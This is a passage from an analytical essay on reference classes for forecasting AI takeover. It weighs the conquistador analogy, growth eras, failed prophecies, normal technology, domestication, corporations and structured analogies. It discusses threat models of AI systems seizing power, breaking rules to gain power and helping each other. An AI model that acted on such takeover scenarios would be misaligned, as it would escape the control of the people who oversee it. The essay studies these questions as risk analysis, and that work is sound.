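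**Technology.** Kokotajlo concludes that a modest technological lead is enough, but this follows only if the conquerors' lead was modest. One reader quoted a military historian who thought it was enormous. In the historian's view, Native American armies were thousands of years behind in military technology, and a Roman legion that could cross the ocean would have had many of the same advantages as the Spaniards. He attributes Portuguese success to their warships, which almost nothing else in the Indian Ocean could beat. If he is right, the conquests show what a large lead in weapons can do, and are weaker evidence about an AI system that is only slightly ahead.

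Kokotajlo replied that he had always accepted that technology was the main factor. He also thinks AI could gain a military advantage from better software alone, such as software for steering drones, aiming weapons and analysing intelligence. These advantages could be substantial, but other countries and companies might have similar software.

Pizarro could draw on Cortés's experience, having interviewed him before setting out, whereas the Inca had heard nothing about the fall of the Aztecs. The Inca let Pizarro pass their defences, walked unarmed into his ambush and went on obeying their captured emperor. Kokotajlo thinks they would have avoided these mistakes if they had known what had happened in Mexico.

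No AI system has taken over a country, but people have been discussing the possibility for decades. This advance warning makes us less like the Inca than like the Japanese in the 1850s, another of Kokotajlo's examples. Japan was far behind the West in technology, but the Dutch had warned its government that an American fleet was coming. Japan kept its leaders away from the visitors, modernised and stayed independent. Kokotajlo suspects that Japan's unity and the Americans' more limited aims mattered more than the warning. What people have read about AI takeovers may also be less useful than what Japan knew, because they haven't met a superintelligence.

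### The same intelligence on both sides

Everyone in these campaigns was human, and there is no reason to think that Spaniards were born cleverer than Aztecs. The conquests are therefore evidence about the effects of technology, organisation, experience and division among defenders, but they include no case of a more intelligent kind of being defeating a less intelligent one.

Kokotajlo thinks his argument is stronger because the conquerors were only as intelligent as their opponents. If they could still win, a system with much greater intelligence should find it easier. But that follows only if the system also has the conquerors' other advantages. Cortés had horses, steel and knowledge of earlier conquests when he landed. A new AI system might have greater intelligence but none of these, and it isn't obvious which would be in the better position.

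Greater intelligence might supply the missing advantages. Kokotajlo suggests that "perhaps" it would bring the same benefits as experience, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to produce new technology quickly. Either could be right. But people dispute the link from intelligence to these advantages more than any other part of the argument, and we can't judge how strong it is from three campaigns in which both sides were equally intelligent.

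### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. He had never heard of Afonso on the morning he began the essay. He thought of Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that he would find similar stories from the same period, and soon found one. That prediction could have failed. However, his search could not have turned up failed conquests, because he was looking only for another success.

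There were plenty of failures:

- Francisco Hernández de Córdoba sailed to Yucatán in 1517 with about 110 men. The Maya killed about half of them in one battle, and he died of his wounds. A Maya warrior who had laughed at the size of the Spanish ships would have been right that day.
- Pánfilo de Narváez led the force that failed to arrest Cortés. In 1528 he marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them ever reached Spanish territory again.
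- Hernando de Soto had helped Pizarro to capture Atahualpa, so he had exactly the experience that Kokotajlo considers important. He landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men. About half survived, and they conquered nothing.
- The Mapuche of southern Chile killed the conquistador Pedro de Valdivia in 1553 and later drove the Spaniards out of their towns south of the Biobío River. They stayed independent until the Chilean army occupied their land in the 1880s.
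- Ming China defeated Portuguese fleets in 1521 and 1522.

When someone at his talk asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. He didn't think they counted against him, because the Americas had only two empires of that size and both fell. The success rate depends heavily on what we count as an attempt:

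| What counts as an attempt | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three campaigns in Kokotajlo's essay | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Those three and 6 lost parties | 3 | 9 | 33% |
| Those three and 12 lost parties | 3 | 15 | 20% |
| All of these and 24 smaller conquests | 27 | 39 | 69% |
| Only the campaigns against the Aztec and Inca empires | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The 24 smaller conquests represent the "dozens" of less spectacular successes that Kokotajlo mentions. None of the rows is the one correct way to count the cases. Counting only attacks on empires makes sense if the lost parties failed because they had nothing to conquer. But that leaves only two cases, which aren't independent because Pizarro copied Cortés. Even if they were independent, and each had only a 30 per cent chance of success, both would succeed 9 per cent of the time.

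The lost parties also help explain why Cortés and Pizarro won. An empire has stores of food, roads, officials who collect tribute and subjects who resent paying it, all of which an invader can use. De Soto found no empire in Florida. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that an AI system in a data centre might achieve little in 10,000 BC but would find plenty to work with today, when billions of phones, computers and people are connected to the internet. In this respect AI is more like the expeditions that succeeded.

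We would expect the winners to look brilliant even if they were mostly lucky. Suppose an expedition has to survive nine dangerous encounters, one for each time its army doubles. With a 90 per cent chance of surviving each encounter, about 39 expeditions in 100 survive all nine. With a 70 per cent chance, only about 4 do. Those 4 have the same record as the 39, so people will credit them with the same genius. Kokotajlo says that Cortés's men came close to annihilation several times. Most of the written evidence also comes from the winners. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish accounts recast exploitation as a just war, so we should be careful about accepting their stories of Spanish cunning.

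People also disagree about what counts as a success. Restall considers it a myth that Spain completed the conquest within a few years, since the Spaniards long ruled through local elites and many areas remained outside their control. Kokotajlo answers that for AI the important date is when effective resistance stops being possible, even if the worst consequences come a century later. That definition is reasonable for his purpose, and it also covers slower takeovers such as the British colonisation of Australia, which *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares with a superintelligence that gradually takes control of resources and institutions.

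Kokotajlo's conclusion still holds, because he claimed only that small forces can occasionally take over large societies, and no number of failed expeditions refutes that. Anyone using these cases to argue that an AI takeover is likely would need to show that small forces usually succeed. That would require a list of encounters compiled by someone who didn't know how they ended. Even a good list might not apply today. One reader asked Kokotajlo why small organisations don't take over weak countries now, if modest advantages are enough. Another answered that armies could once feed themselves from the land they invaded, but modern war needs supplies that an invader can't collect on the way.

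A low success rate could still be dangerous if there were many attempts. If each attempt by an AI system to seize power had a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five would succeed would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. This assumes that people learn nothing from the failures, but the Mapuche did learn. Lautaro, their leader in 1553, had been Valdivia's servant and looked after Spanish horses. He escaped, taught his people how the Spaniards fought, and led the attack in which Valdivia died.

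## Growth eras, failed prophecies and ordinary technologies: how rival comparisons lead to deadlock

Whether small expeditions usually succeeded depends on which expeditions we count. The same problem arises when people ask what sort of event the arrival of superintelligence would be. Some compare it to the beginning of farming, others to the Second Coming or the electric motor, and each comparison gives us a different set of past cases to judge by.

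People who forecast from the record of similar cases, rather than the details of the present one, are taking the outside view. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told a story that shows its appeal. In the 1970s he and some colleagues were writing a high-school course on judgement and expected to finish in about two years. One of them then recalled that about 40 per cent of similar teams had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished the course after eight years.

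### An argument on a mailing list

In October 2005, members of a futurist mailing list discussed whether anyone could forecast AI using an outside view. Yudkowsky (2005) argued in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that nobody could. He thought that an outside view needs data that are nearly independent and identically distributed, like repeated rolls of one die, and that no past events are similar enough to AI.

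The economist Robin Hanson thought this was far too strict. He suggested collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how many came true and how long they took. Even someone who knew nothing else about AI could then estimate its chances.

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what he would find when he chose this class, and could instead have chosen predictions about technology or predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had a ready-made list of the predictions Hanson wanted, so someone would have to decide which ones belonged, and would probably remember the ones that suited their thesis. Kahneman's team didn't have to make that choice, because their colleague knew what had happened to other people who tried almost exactly the same thing.

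### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson also had a reference class with numerical data. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes two million years of economic history as a few long eras. Growth is steady within each era and much faster than in the era before. The paper places the growth of animal brains before the first era.

In a version revised in 2000, he fitted two models to estimates of world output. One simply adds the output of the eras together. The other blends an old era's output *x* with a new era's output *y*:

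(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, this is the simple sum. A larger *a* makes the switch between eras sharper, and a smaller one makes it more gradual. Hanson's best fit was 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry, which means that the Industrial Revolution is still going on. The models give these doubling times:

| Era | Simple sum | Blended model |
|---|---|---|
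| Animal brains | 34 million years | 34 million years |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| An unnamed era from 1730 | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| The next era, if the pattern continues | about 3 weeks to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

For the last row, Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would match one of the earlier ones. In the blended model, each new era grew roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the last, and dividing 6.3 years by those numbers gives one to two weeks. The simple sum includes two much smaller speed-ups, so its range extends to four years. The choice of model can therefore change the forecast more than 100-fold, even with the same data and reference class.

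Hanson's other forecasts vary too. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) gave a doubling time between one month and four years. A decade later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that growth might speed up 60- to 250-fold, so that an economy that now doubles in 15 years would double in "a week to a month". But a speedup of that size would cut 15 years to between three weeks and three months. His shorter times make more sense if we start from the blended model's 6.3 years. Yudkowsky later summarised the argument using the doubling times from the simple sum together with a projection of one to two weeks, which fits the blended model.

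Hanson preferred the blended model, but the simple sum did better in one of his tests. When he fitted both to data from before 1900, the simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the blended model predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

He also argued that because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, machines that could do most human jobs and be made quickly in factories would remove the main limit on growth. This causal argument is a good reason to expect AI to speed up growth, but it doesn't depend on what happened when people took up farming. He needs the earlier eras only to estimate the number of weeks, which is the least reliable part of his argument.

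Other people doubt that history divides into eras at all. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines the rival view that growth accelerated continuously for most of the past 10,000 years. In the simplest version, the growth rate *g* depends on output *y* as

*g* = *s* × *y*^*B*

where *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, the economy doubles at regular intervals. If *B* is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* estimated *B* at about 0.55, which makes each doubling take only 68 per cent as long as the last. The times then add up to a finite total, so output would become infinite after about 3.2 times the length of the first doubling. No real economy could do that, so the model must break down somewhere. The commenter also admitted that the data are very bad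 and that growth may have come in bursts after all.

AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that if economic growth falls into separate eras, forecasters might expect slower growth for now and then a sudden jump. *A note on historical economic growth* accepts Hanson's projection as a reasonable best guess, but finds no strong reason to expect new eras to follow any pattern.

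### Failed prophecies

In 2010 a contributor to the forum LessWrong, writing as taw, put AI in a very different class, that of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. People have always held such beliefs, and in *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* taw put their success rate at 0 per cent. The American preacher William Miller, for example, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by 1844. Given this record, taw thought that people who expected machine intelligence to transform the world should consider it very unlikely, and challenged them to find a convincing class in which superhuman AI did well.

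This comparison rests on the claim that hope and fear lead people to expect a new world whether or not one is coming, so the number of people who expect superintelligence is weak evidence that it will arrive. That warning is fair, but it doesn't apply to evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's hopes, such as measurements of what AI systems can do, and Miller had no evidence of that kind.

A record of no successes also leaves some chance of success next time. Laplace's rule of succession estimates that chance after *n* failures in a row as 1/(*n* + 2), so after 200 failed prophecies the next would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of coming true. The rule assumes that the next prophecy is much like the others, and people dispute whether that holds for AI. taw agreed that such a record gives only probabilities, and that past cases are hardly ever independent.

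The record is even weaker evidence about predictions that everyone will die. It would contain no correct ones however dangerous the world had been, because nobody would have survived to record them.

Yudkowsky complained that taw's rule amounted to "nothing ever happens for the first time", and pointed to the Wright brothers. Another reader defended taw, saying the example leaves out everyone who promised something amazing and failed. Before 1903, someone who had heard many such promises would have been right to doubt most of them. The difficulty is telling which ones to take seriously. Birds had already shown that things heavier than air can fly, which was a better guide than the record of failed inventors.

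### How the dispute got its name

Yudkowsky also answered taw with a joke. He put taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, gave that class a success rate of zero as well, and added "PONG". He wrote that it was now taw's move in "the wonderful game of Reference Class Tennis". People now use the name for disputes in which each side answers the other's reference class with one that favours its own conclusion.

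A reader objected that taw expected slow change, not a future identical to the past. When another reader asked why taw's scepticism belonged in that class, Yudkowsky said that it didn't, and that he didn't believe in arguing by assigning views to classes.

He explained why in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). If he had to choose a class, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life, when natural selection began, and the appearance of human design alongside it. The lesson would be that people who expect things to go on much as before end up looking far too cautious. But he didn't want to rely on this class either. If AI suddenly transformed the world, people would afterwards compare it to the origin of life. If growth sped up everywhere, they would compare it to farming, and if nothing happened, to Daniel's apocalypse.

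Yudkowsky's alternative was to think about causes and settle for vague predictions. He had given an example in 2008, in a debate with Hanson that the two later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Computers had improved at a steady rate for decades, but human engineers had done the work. If minds that ran a million times faster took over that work, he argued, progress ought to speed up, though he wouldn't say by how much.

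### When the outside view works

Yudkowsky did accept the outside view for homework. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. In another, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week early, while those who made no such plans expected to finish four days early. Both groups finished about three days early, so detailed planning made the forecasts worse.

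He thought this worked because the new essay differs from past essays no more than they differ from each other, the same habits cause the delay each time, and there are plenty of past cases. He saw no reason to conclude from the homework results that people should stop considering arguments about AI.

It isn't enough that the members of a class differ from each other as much as they differ from AI, because any sufficiently mixed class meets that condition. Hanson's eras arguably meet it, since the growth of animal brains is at least as unlike farming as farming is unlike AI. But they fail the other conditions, because there are only a handful of eras and nobody has shown that the same forces produced them all.

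Hanson replied that he had never tried to stop the discussion and had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He thought every argument relies on abstractions, which keep some details and ignore others. In the 2008 debate, he had illustrated this with a hammer. Someone who wants to know how hard it is to carry needs its weight and volume, while someone who wants to hang it on a wall as decoration needs its texture and colour. Neither description is deeper. He wanted people to ask what any abstraction leaves out, how ambiguous it is and how well it has worked before. Thousands of researchers had tested the ideas economists use to study growth, but Yudkowsky had worked out many of his ideas about intelligence himself, and few others had used them.

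Hanson's abstractions led him to compare self-improving AI with the work of Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools to help them build better tools. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. They lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominance. Hanson asked why a small AI project should do so much better.

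Yudkowsky called the comparison "flabbergasting". He answered that people choose weight and volume because they picture somebody carrying the hammer. If the object were a thin pin ten feet long, they would realise at once that shape matters too. So they use causal reasoning to choose an abstraction, even if they then forget having done so.

This seems right, but it doesn't make his own abstractions reliable. A causal story about intelligence can also leave out something important, and Hanson was right to ask for a record. But economists' record comes from economies in which people did nearly all the thinking, and the two men disagreed partly about whether it applies to an economy run by machines. Hanson himself saw a 25 to 50 per cent chance that the series of eras wouldn't continue roughly as before. He gave less than a 1 per cent chance that a single AI system would suddenly go from almost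 powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10 per cent.

### One event, many classes

Philosophers knew about this difficulty long before debates about AI. In the nineteenth century, John Venn considered the chance that John Smith, an Englishman of fifty with consumption, would live to sixty-one. Most Englishmen of fifty lived that long, but most people with consumption didn't. Smith also belonged to countless other groups.

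In general, if an event *X* belongs to classes *A* and *B*, it often happens that

Pr(*X* | *A*) ≠ Pr(*X* | *B*)

and nothing in the definition of probability determines which to use. The obvious answer is to look at cases that belong to both, but the two separate figures may tell us almost nothing about those. Suppose that 90 of the 100 cases in *A* succeeded, that 20 of the 100 in *B* did, and that ten cases belong to both. All ten could be among the successes or all ten among the failures, so the success rate in the overlap could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

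The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended judging a case by the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But there may be good statistics for Englishmen and for people with consumption, and none for Englishmen with consumption. Similarly, AI is a technology, it could change the rate of economic growth, and people have prophesied about it, but there is no list of earlier cases with all three features.

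Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that defining probability differently doesn't solve the reference class problem. The problem is most obvious when probability is defined as a frequency, but he found versions of it in the other main theories. The theories that avoid it constrain probabilities so little that they give no guidance.

Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, Smith has one chance of reaching sixty-one given that he is an Englishman of fifty and another given that he has consumption, but no single chance independent of such conditions. Hanson and taw could then both be right about their own classes. They contradict each other only when they drop the condition and state the chance for AI itself. Hájek acknowledged that people still have to decide which conditional probability to act on.

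### AI as a normal technology

The most detailed of the reassuring comparisons is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI's effects will probably spread over decades and that people can stay in control of it by familiar means. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

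They claim that a technology changes the economy only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. Electric power shows how long this can take. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

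Narayanan and Kapoor see similar delays with AI. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its makers tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Such failures make people careful in areas where mistakes can do serious harm, and laws often require them to be. The essay also cites a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but this use came to only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

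The most serious objection is that electricity couldn't redesign a factory. A sufficiently capable AI system might work out how an organisation should use it, train the staff, or run a new company with no old habits to change. Its developers could also use it for their own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the delays come from outside the technology. Greater intelligence doesn't remove the need to run slow experiments, earn customers' trust and settle who is liable for mistakes. This is a good reply about hospitals, but it is less convincing about a system that breaks rules to gain power, because licensing requirements wouldn't delay it.

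Some technologies have also had enormous effects before they spread. The first nuclear chain reaction took place in December 1942, and the United States destroyed two cities with nuclear weapons in August 1945. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Slow public adoption is therefore weak evidence that a technology can't do great harm early on.

In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster change. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until much more capable systems exist, and that such systems wouldn't be normal if developers built and deployed them soon. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about when those systems will come and how much they could do, and the history of electric motors can't settle either question.

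### Domesticated animals

Barnett's golden retriever is one of many animals that people have made safe through selective breeding. The best evidence that this works comes from an experiment on silver foxes that the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959. His team tested how each fox reacted to people and bred only the tamest, about a fifth of the females and a smaller share of the males. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups were what the team called elite, meaning they whined for attention and licked people like dogs. After forty years the figure was 70 to 80 per cent.

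Breeders have an equation for this:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*S* is how far the chosen parents are above the average, *R* is how far their offspring are above it, and *h*² is the proportion of *S* that the parents pass on. The team estimated *h*² for the foxes' reactions to people at about 0.35. So if the parents scored ten points above average for tameness, their pups would score about three and a half points above it.

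People who compare AI with domesticated animals need a similar link. Developers reward good behaviour in training, but the comparison depends on how much of that behaviour remains when a system is more capable and has more opportunities to do harm. Nobody knows the equivalent of *h*² for that step. The fox experiment didn't test it, because the fortieth generation was no better than the first at outwitting its keepers. AI developers, however, increase their systems' abilities while still trying to shape the systems' behaviour.

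Domestication also makes animals safe only in the ways breeders select for. People have kept cattle for some 10,000 years, but dairy bulls, which farmers choose mainly for the milk their daughters produce, are still notoriously dangerous.

A defender of the comparison can answer that developers have advantages over breeders. They can test a system in thousands of situations, copy a good one exactly and try to examine its internal workings. These advantages make careful selection more promising for AI than it was for foxes but, as with chimps and retrievers, we can judge them only by studying AI. The fox experiment is also less impressive than it first appears. In 2019 a group of biologists pointed out that Belyaev's team hadn't started with wild foxes, but with foxes from fur farms whose animals had lived in captivity for generations.

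### Corporations

Grace, who wrote about trading with ants, challenged the whole argument for AI risk in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). The argument says that superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, that those goals will probably differ from ours, and that we will therefore lose control of the future. She rewrote it with corporations in place of AI systems. A corporation pursues profit, which isn't the same as human welfare, and it can do far more than any one person. By the same reasoning, corporations should have ruined the world. Because few people expect corporations to wipe us out, despite the real problems they cause, she concluded that the argument proves too much.

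Unlike the other comparisons, Grace's can work even if AI doesn't resemble corporations overall. It requires only that corporations meet the conditions in the argument as people usually state it. If they do, those conditions aren't enough to produce a catastrophe.

The obvious objection is that corporations consist of people. Employees can refuse orders, report crimes or go home, and a company can't make decisions much faster than its staff can think. A large group also isn't necessarily cleverer than its best members. In 1999 Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. He won in 62 moves. A corporation may therefore be superhuman in what it can produce but not in how well it plans, whereas a superintelligence would be superhuman in both.

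Grace had anticipated this. She argued that if corporations are safe because they consist of people, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough, then anyone making the argument about AI should mention those things and show that AI systems differ in the relevant way. That is reasonable, and people who fear superintelligence can try to do it. They could point out, for example, that a system that needs no human staff has no employees who might refuse to cooperate.

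They can also question whether the record of corporations is as good as Grace assumes. The East India Company began as a group of London merchants in 1600. By 1803 it had an army of about 200,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's, and it ruled much of India. Parliament regulated it from the 1770s, but the Crown took over its territories only in 1858, after a rebellion that killed a great many people. A defender of corporations can reply that it was one company among millions and that a government eventually brought it under control, although by then it had ruled Bengal for about a century.

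## How to decide between rival analogies

An AI takeover looks likely if we compare the AI to Cortés, and unlikely if we compare it to an ordinary corporation. Both set out to get rich, but only Cortés overthrew the government in his way. People tend to defend such comparisons as wholes, which leads to "reference-class tennis", where each side keeps insisting on its own comparison. There are better ways to choose between analogies, although they are all less conclusive than their users would like.

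### Comparing causes

One way to decide between rival analogies is to pick a single conclusion and compare them only on the factors that would produce it. If the conclusion is that AI systems would take control against human wishes, the factors are what anyone needs to seize control: a motive, enough strength, followers who go along, and opponents who can't stop them in time.

| What a takeover needs | Cortés's expedition | A large corporation | AI systems |
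|---|---|---|---|
| Aims that control would serve | Yes. He wanted gold and land, and needed a success to excuse an illegal expedition | Yes. Control could raise profits | Unknown |
| Enough strength | Only with local allies | Rarely. Most have no armed force | Probably not yet, but a superintelligence might |
| Followers who go along | Mostly. He destroyed his ships, so his men couldn't leave | Often not. Staff can refuse, resign or report it | Unknown |
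| Opponents who can't stop it in time | Yes. The governor of Cuba tried and failed | No. Courts and police are close by | Not while developers can switch the systems off |
| Result | He took control | Nearly all obey the government | ? |

Anyone who wants to add a row to the table has to explain how that feature affected the result in at least one column, so the table leaves out the century, the weapons and the language. The two cases match in the first row, so people who disagree about which is the better guide don't need to argue about greed. The cases differ in the other three rows, and we can't tell from two cases which of those differences mattered.

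A third case can help if it resembles Cortés's in every row but one. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the head of the KGB and other senior officials tried to seize power in Moscow. They commanded the army and the security forces, and they had confined the president to his holiday home. But an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. The large crowds defending the building may have contributed to the failure, but the case still suggests that a takeover can fail because followers refuse, even when the other conditions seem to hold. So it would be useful to know whether AI systems would refuse to help each other, and researchers can test that on current systems.

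Making the table doesn't resolve its unknown cells. Its rows also depend on someone's idea of how takeovers happen. They come from conquests and coups, so they are a poor fit for a slow loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another and later find they can't take them back.

### Choosing cases by a rule

The Moscow coup could be as selective a choice as Cortés. Barnett's remedy was to search for all the relevant cases, whichever side they favour, and work out how often the outcome occurs. Doing this properly requires writing down which cases count before searching. A rule for conquests might include every armed expedition between 1450 and 1600 that landed fewer than 1,000 people in a territory their country had never ruled. That would include the failures that Kokotajlo left out by searching for successes.

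A fixed rule stops people from dropping cases once they see the results, but they can still choose a rule whose result they can guess. The two sides should therefore agree on a rule before counting, or each propose one and publish both counts.

People who agree on which past cases are relevant can still reach opposite forecasts, because the average outcome may be bad even if outcomes have been improving. In the comments on *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson suggested judging future contact with aliens by past contacts. A critic asked why he didn't instead plot how contacts had become more peaceful as technology improved, and extrapolate to extremely peaceful aliens.

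A 2013 LessWrong post, *Model Combination and Adjustment*, recommends using several reference classes, giving more weight to the more relevant ones, and then adjusting for anything unusual about the present case. For example, someone predicting whether they will enjoy a restaurant in an unfamiliar city might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own liking for Asian food. If they then eat a miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, they should adjust their prediction, because none of the earlier evidence accounted for it. The post also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others.

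This advice guards against relying on one badly chosen class, but it doesn't produce a definite number. Suppose that small expeditions suggest a 20 per cent chance of a takeover and corporations suggest 0.1 per cent. With equal weights, the average is about 10 per cent. Some forecasters would instead take the geometric mean of the odds:

√(0.25 × 0.001) ≈ 0.016

This gives a chance of about 1.6 per cent. If we go back to the simple average but give expeditions four times the weight of corporations, the answer is 16 per cent, and with the weights reversed it is 4 per cent. So the two sides can continue the same dispute by arguing about weights. Election forecasters can learn from earlier elections which polls to trust, but there is no such record for superintelligence.

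### Structured analogies

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested whether analogies work better when people use them systematically, by comparing a structured procedure with the unaided judgement of experts. They suspected that people usually find one analogy that supports their forecast and then stop looking.

When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, officials relied only on a comparison with the British port of Milford Haven. Two critics pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later a supertanker ran aground near there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil.

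An earlier version of the study, Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, describes the procedure in detail:

1. An administrator writes a short, unbiased description of the situation and, if possible, a list of outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogous cases as possible.
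4. The expert lists how each case is like and unlike the present one, rates their similarity from 0 to 10, and matches what happened to one of the listed outcomes.
5. The administrator derives a forecast by a fixed rule. In this study, the rule was to take the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

For example, one expert who considered a hostile bid for a telephone company recalled a bank takeover, a merger of government agencies and a merger of two facilities, and rated them 8, 4 and 3. The rule therefore used the bank takeover and forecast that the bid would succeed at about the price offered.

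The study used eight real conflicts, with the details disguised where experts might have recognised them. They included a nurses' pay dispute, a strike threat by professional athletes and a confrontation between two countries over a dam. These were the average results:

| Source of the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Experts' own forecasts after listing analogies | 42% |
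| The fixed rule | 46% |
| The fixed rule, when the expert knew two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The rule did better than the experts partly because the experts sometimes ignored their own analogies. In 22 cases, an expert's forecast contradicted the analogies the expert had listed. Those forecasts were right 25 per cent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time. Years of work in conflict management didn't improve accuracy, but knowing several similar cases did, and so did knowing them at first hand.

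Pooling all the experts' analogies made the forecasts worse. Green and Armstrong tried four ways of pooling them, and the resulting forecasts were right only 39 or 40 per cent of the time. Combining analogies is therefore not always better than choosing the closest one.

The evidence is fairly thin. Green and Armstrong had 97 forecasts from analogies and 106 from unaided judgement, and most of the difference in accuracy came from two conflicts, the athletes' strike and the dam. In the nurses' dispute, the unaided experts did better. Green and Armstrong didn't select the experts or assign them to methods at random. Some of the experts they asked to use analogies couldn't think of any, and the 44 forecasts from this group were counted as unaided. With those forecasts included, their figures imply that forecasts from the experts asked to use analogies were right about 42 per cent of the time.

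Later research has also favoured structured analogies. Litsiou, Polychronakis, Karami and colleagues, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, asked 55 people with some expertise to forecast the results of a disguised space mission. A simpler version of the method beat unaided judgement, and groups that pooled their analogies did better still. Green and Armstrong, by contrast, had found no benefit from collaboration. The later study covered only one mission, so it can't show when groups help.

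Nobody has experienced the arrival of a superintelligence, the way a union negotiator may have experienced a dozen strikes, so an expert's similarity ratings would be guesses that nobody could check against results. The method is more promising for narrower questions, such as how a company would respond if its AI system broke into somebody else's computers. Many people have dealt with security breaches and product recalls, and they could list cases that turned out well and badly.

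### Lists of likenesses and differences

Government officials often have to decide before anyone can run a study. At Harvard, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May taught them a quicker exercise, published in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Officials first sort their beliefs about the present situation into what is known, unclear and presumed. When an analogy comes to mind, they write down how it resembles the present case and how it differs.

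One of Neustadt and May's cases began in February 1976, when a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that seemed to be related to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918. President Ford soon announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The likeness was alarming, but unlike in 1918, doctors had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows flu, and the virus hadn't spread beyond the base. The pandemic never came, and in December the government stopped the programme because some of the more than 40 million people vaccinated had developed a rare form of paralysis.

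During the planning, an adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what new evidence would justify changing course. His colleagues didn't pursue the question. Neustadt and May recommend asking it about every important presumption, because people have to say what they expect to happen in order to answer it.

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied decisions with worse consequences in *Analogies at War* (1992). According to Green and Armstrong, he concluded that American officials based most of their early decisions about the Vietnam War on forecasts from analogies. Some officials thought of Munich, others of Korea, where the United States had saved the South from a communist invasion in 1950, or of Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954.

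Khong thinks the Korean War analogy had the most influence. It suggested that American troops could save South Vietnam, but also that China might enter the war, as it had in Korea, if they attacked the North too hard. This helps explain why President Johnson chose gradual escalation over both withdrawal and an all-out attack. Sceptics suspect that officials choose a policy first and use analogies to sell it. Khong replies that the officials used the same analogies in private, when they had no public to persuade.

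In October 1964 George Ball, a senior official, listed the differences between Korea and Vietnam. In Korea, the United States had fought under a United Nations mandate with many allies, defending a stable government against an open invasion. He thought none of this was true of Vietnam, and he took the French defeat there more seriously as a parallel. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, responded by listing differences between France in 1954 and the United States in 1965. For example, France had been a colonial power, and its people had turned against the war. In July 1965 Johnson approved a large increase in troops.

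Both men's lists contained real differences, but listing them gave Johnson no way to rank them. Ball's were more useful because they concerned what had helped the United States succeed in Korea. One of Bundy's was only temporary, since many Americans later turned against the war too. Similarly, people can still switch off an AI system, which makes it different from Cortés, but that difference might not last.

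### Predictions made in advance

Alexander's question also works on analogies. If people who favour different ones say what they expect to see before it happens, the result can count for one and against another. With *A* and *B* for two rival hypotheses, each taken from a different analogy, and *E* for what people observe, the rule is

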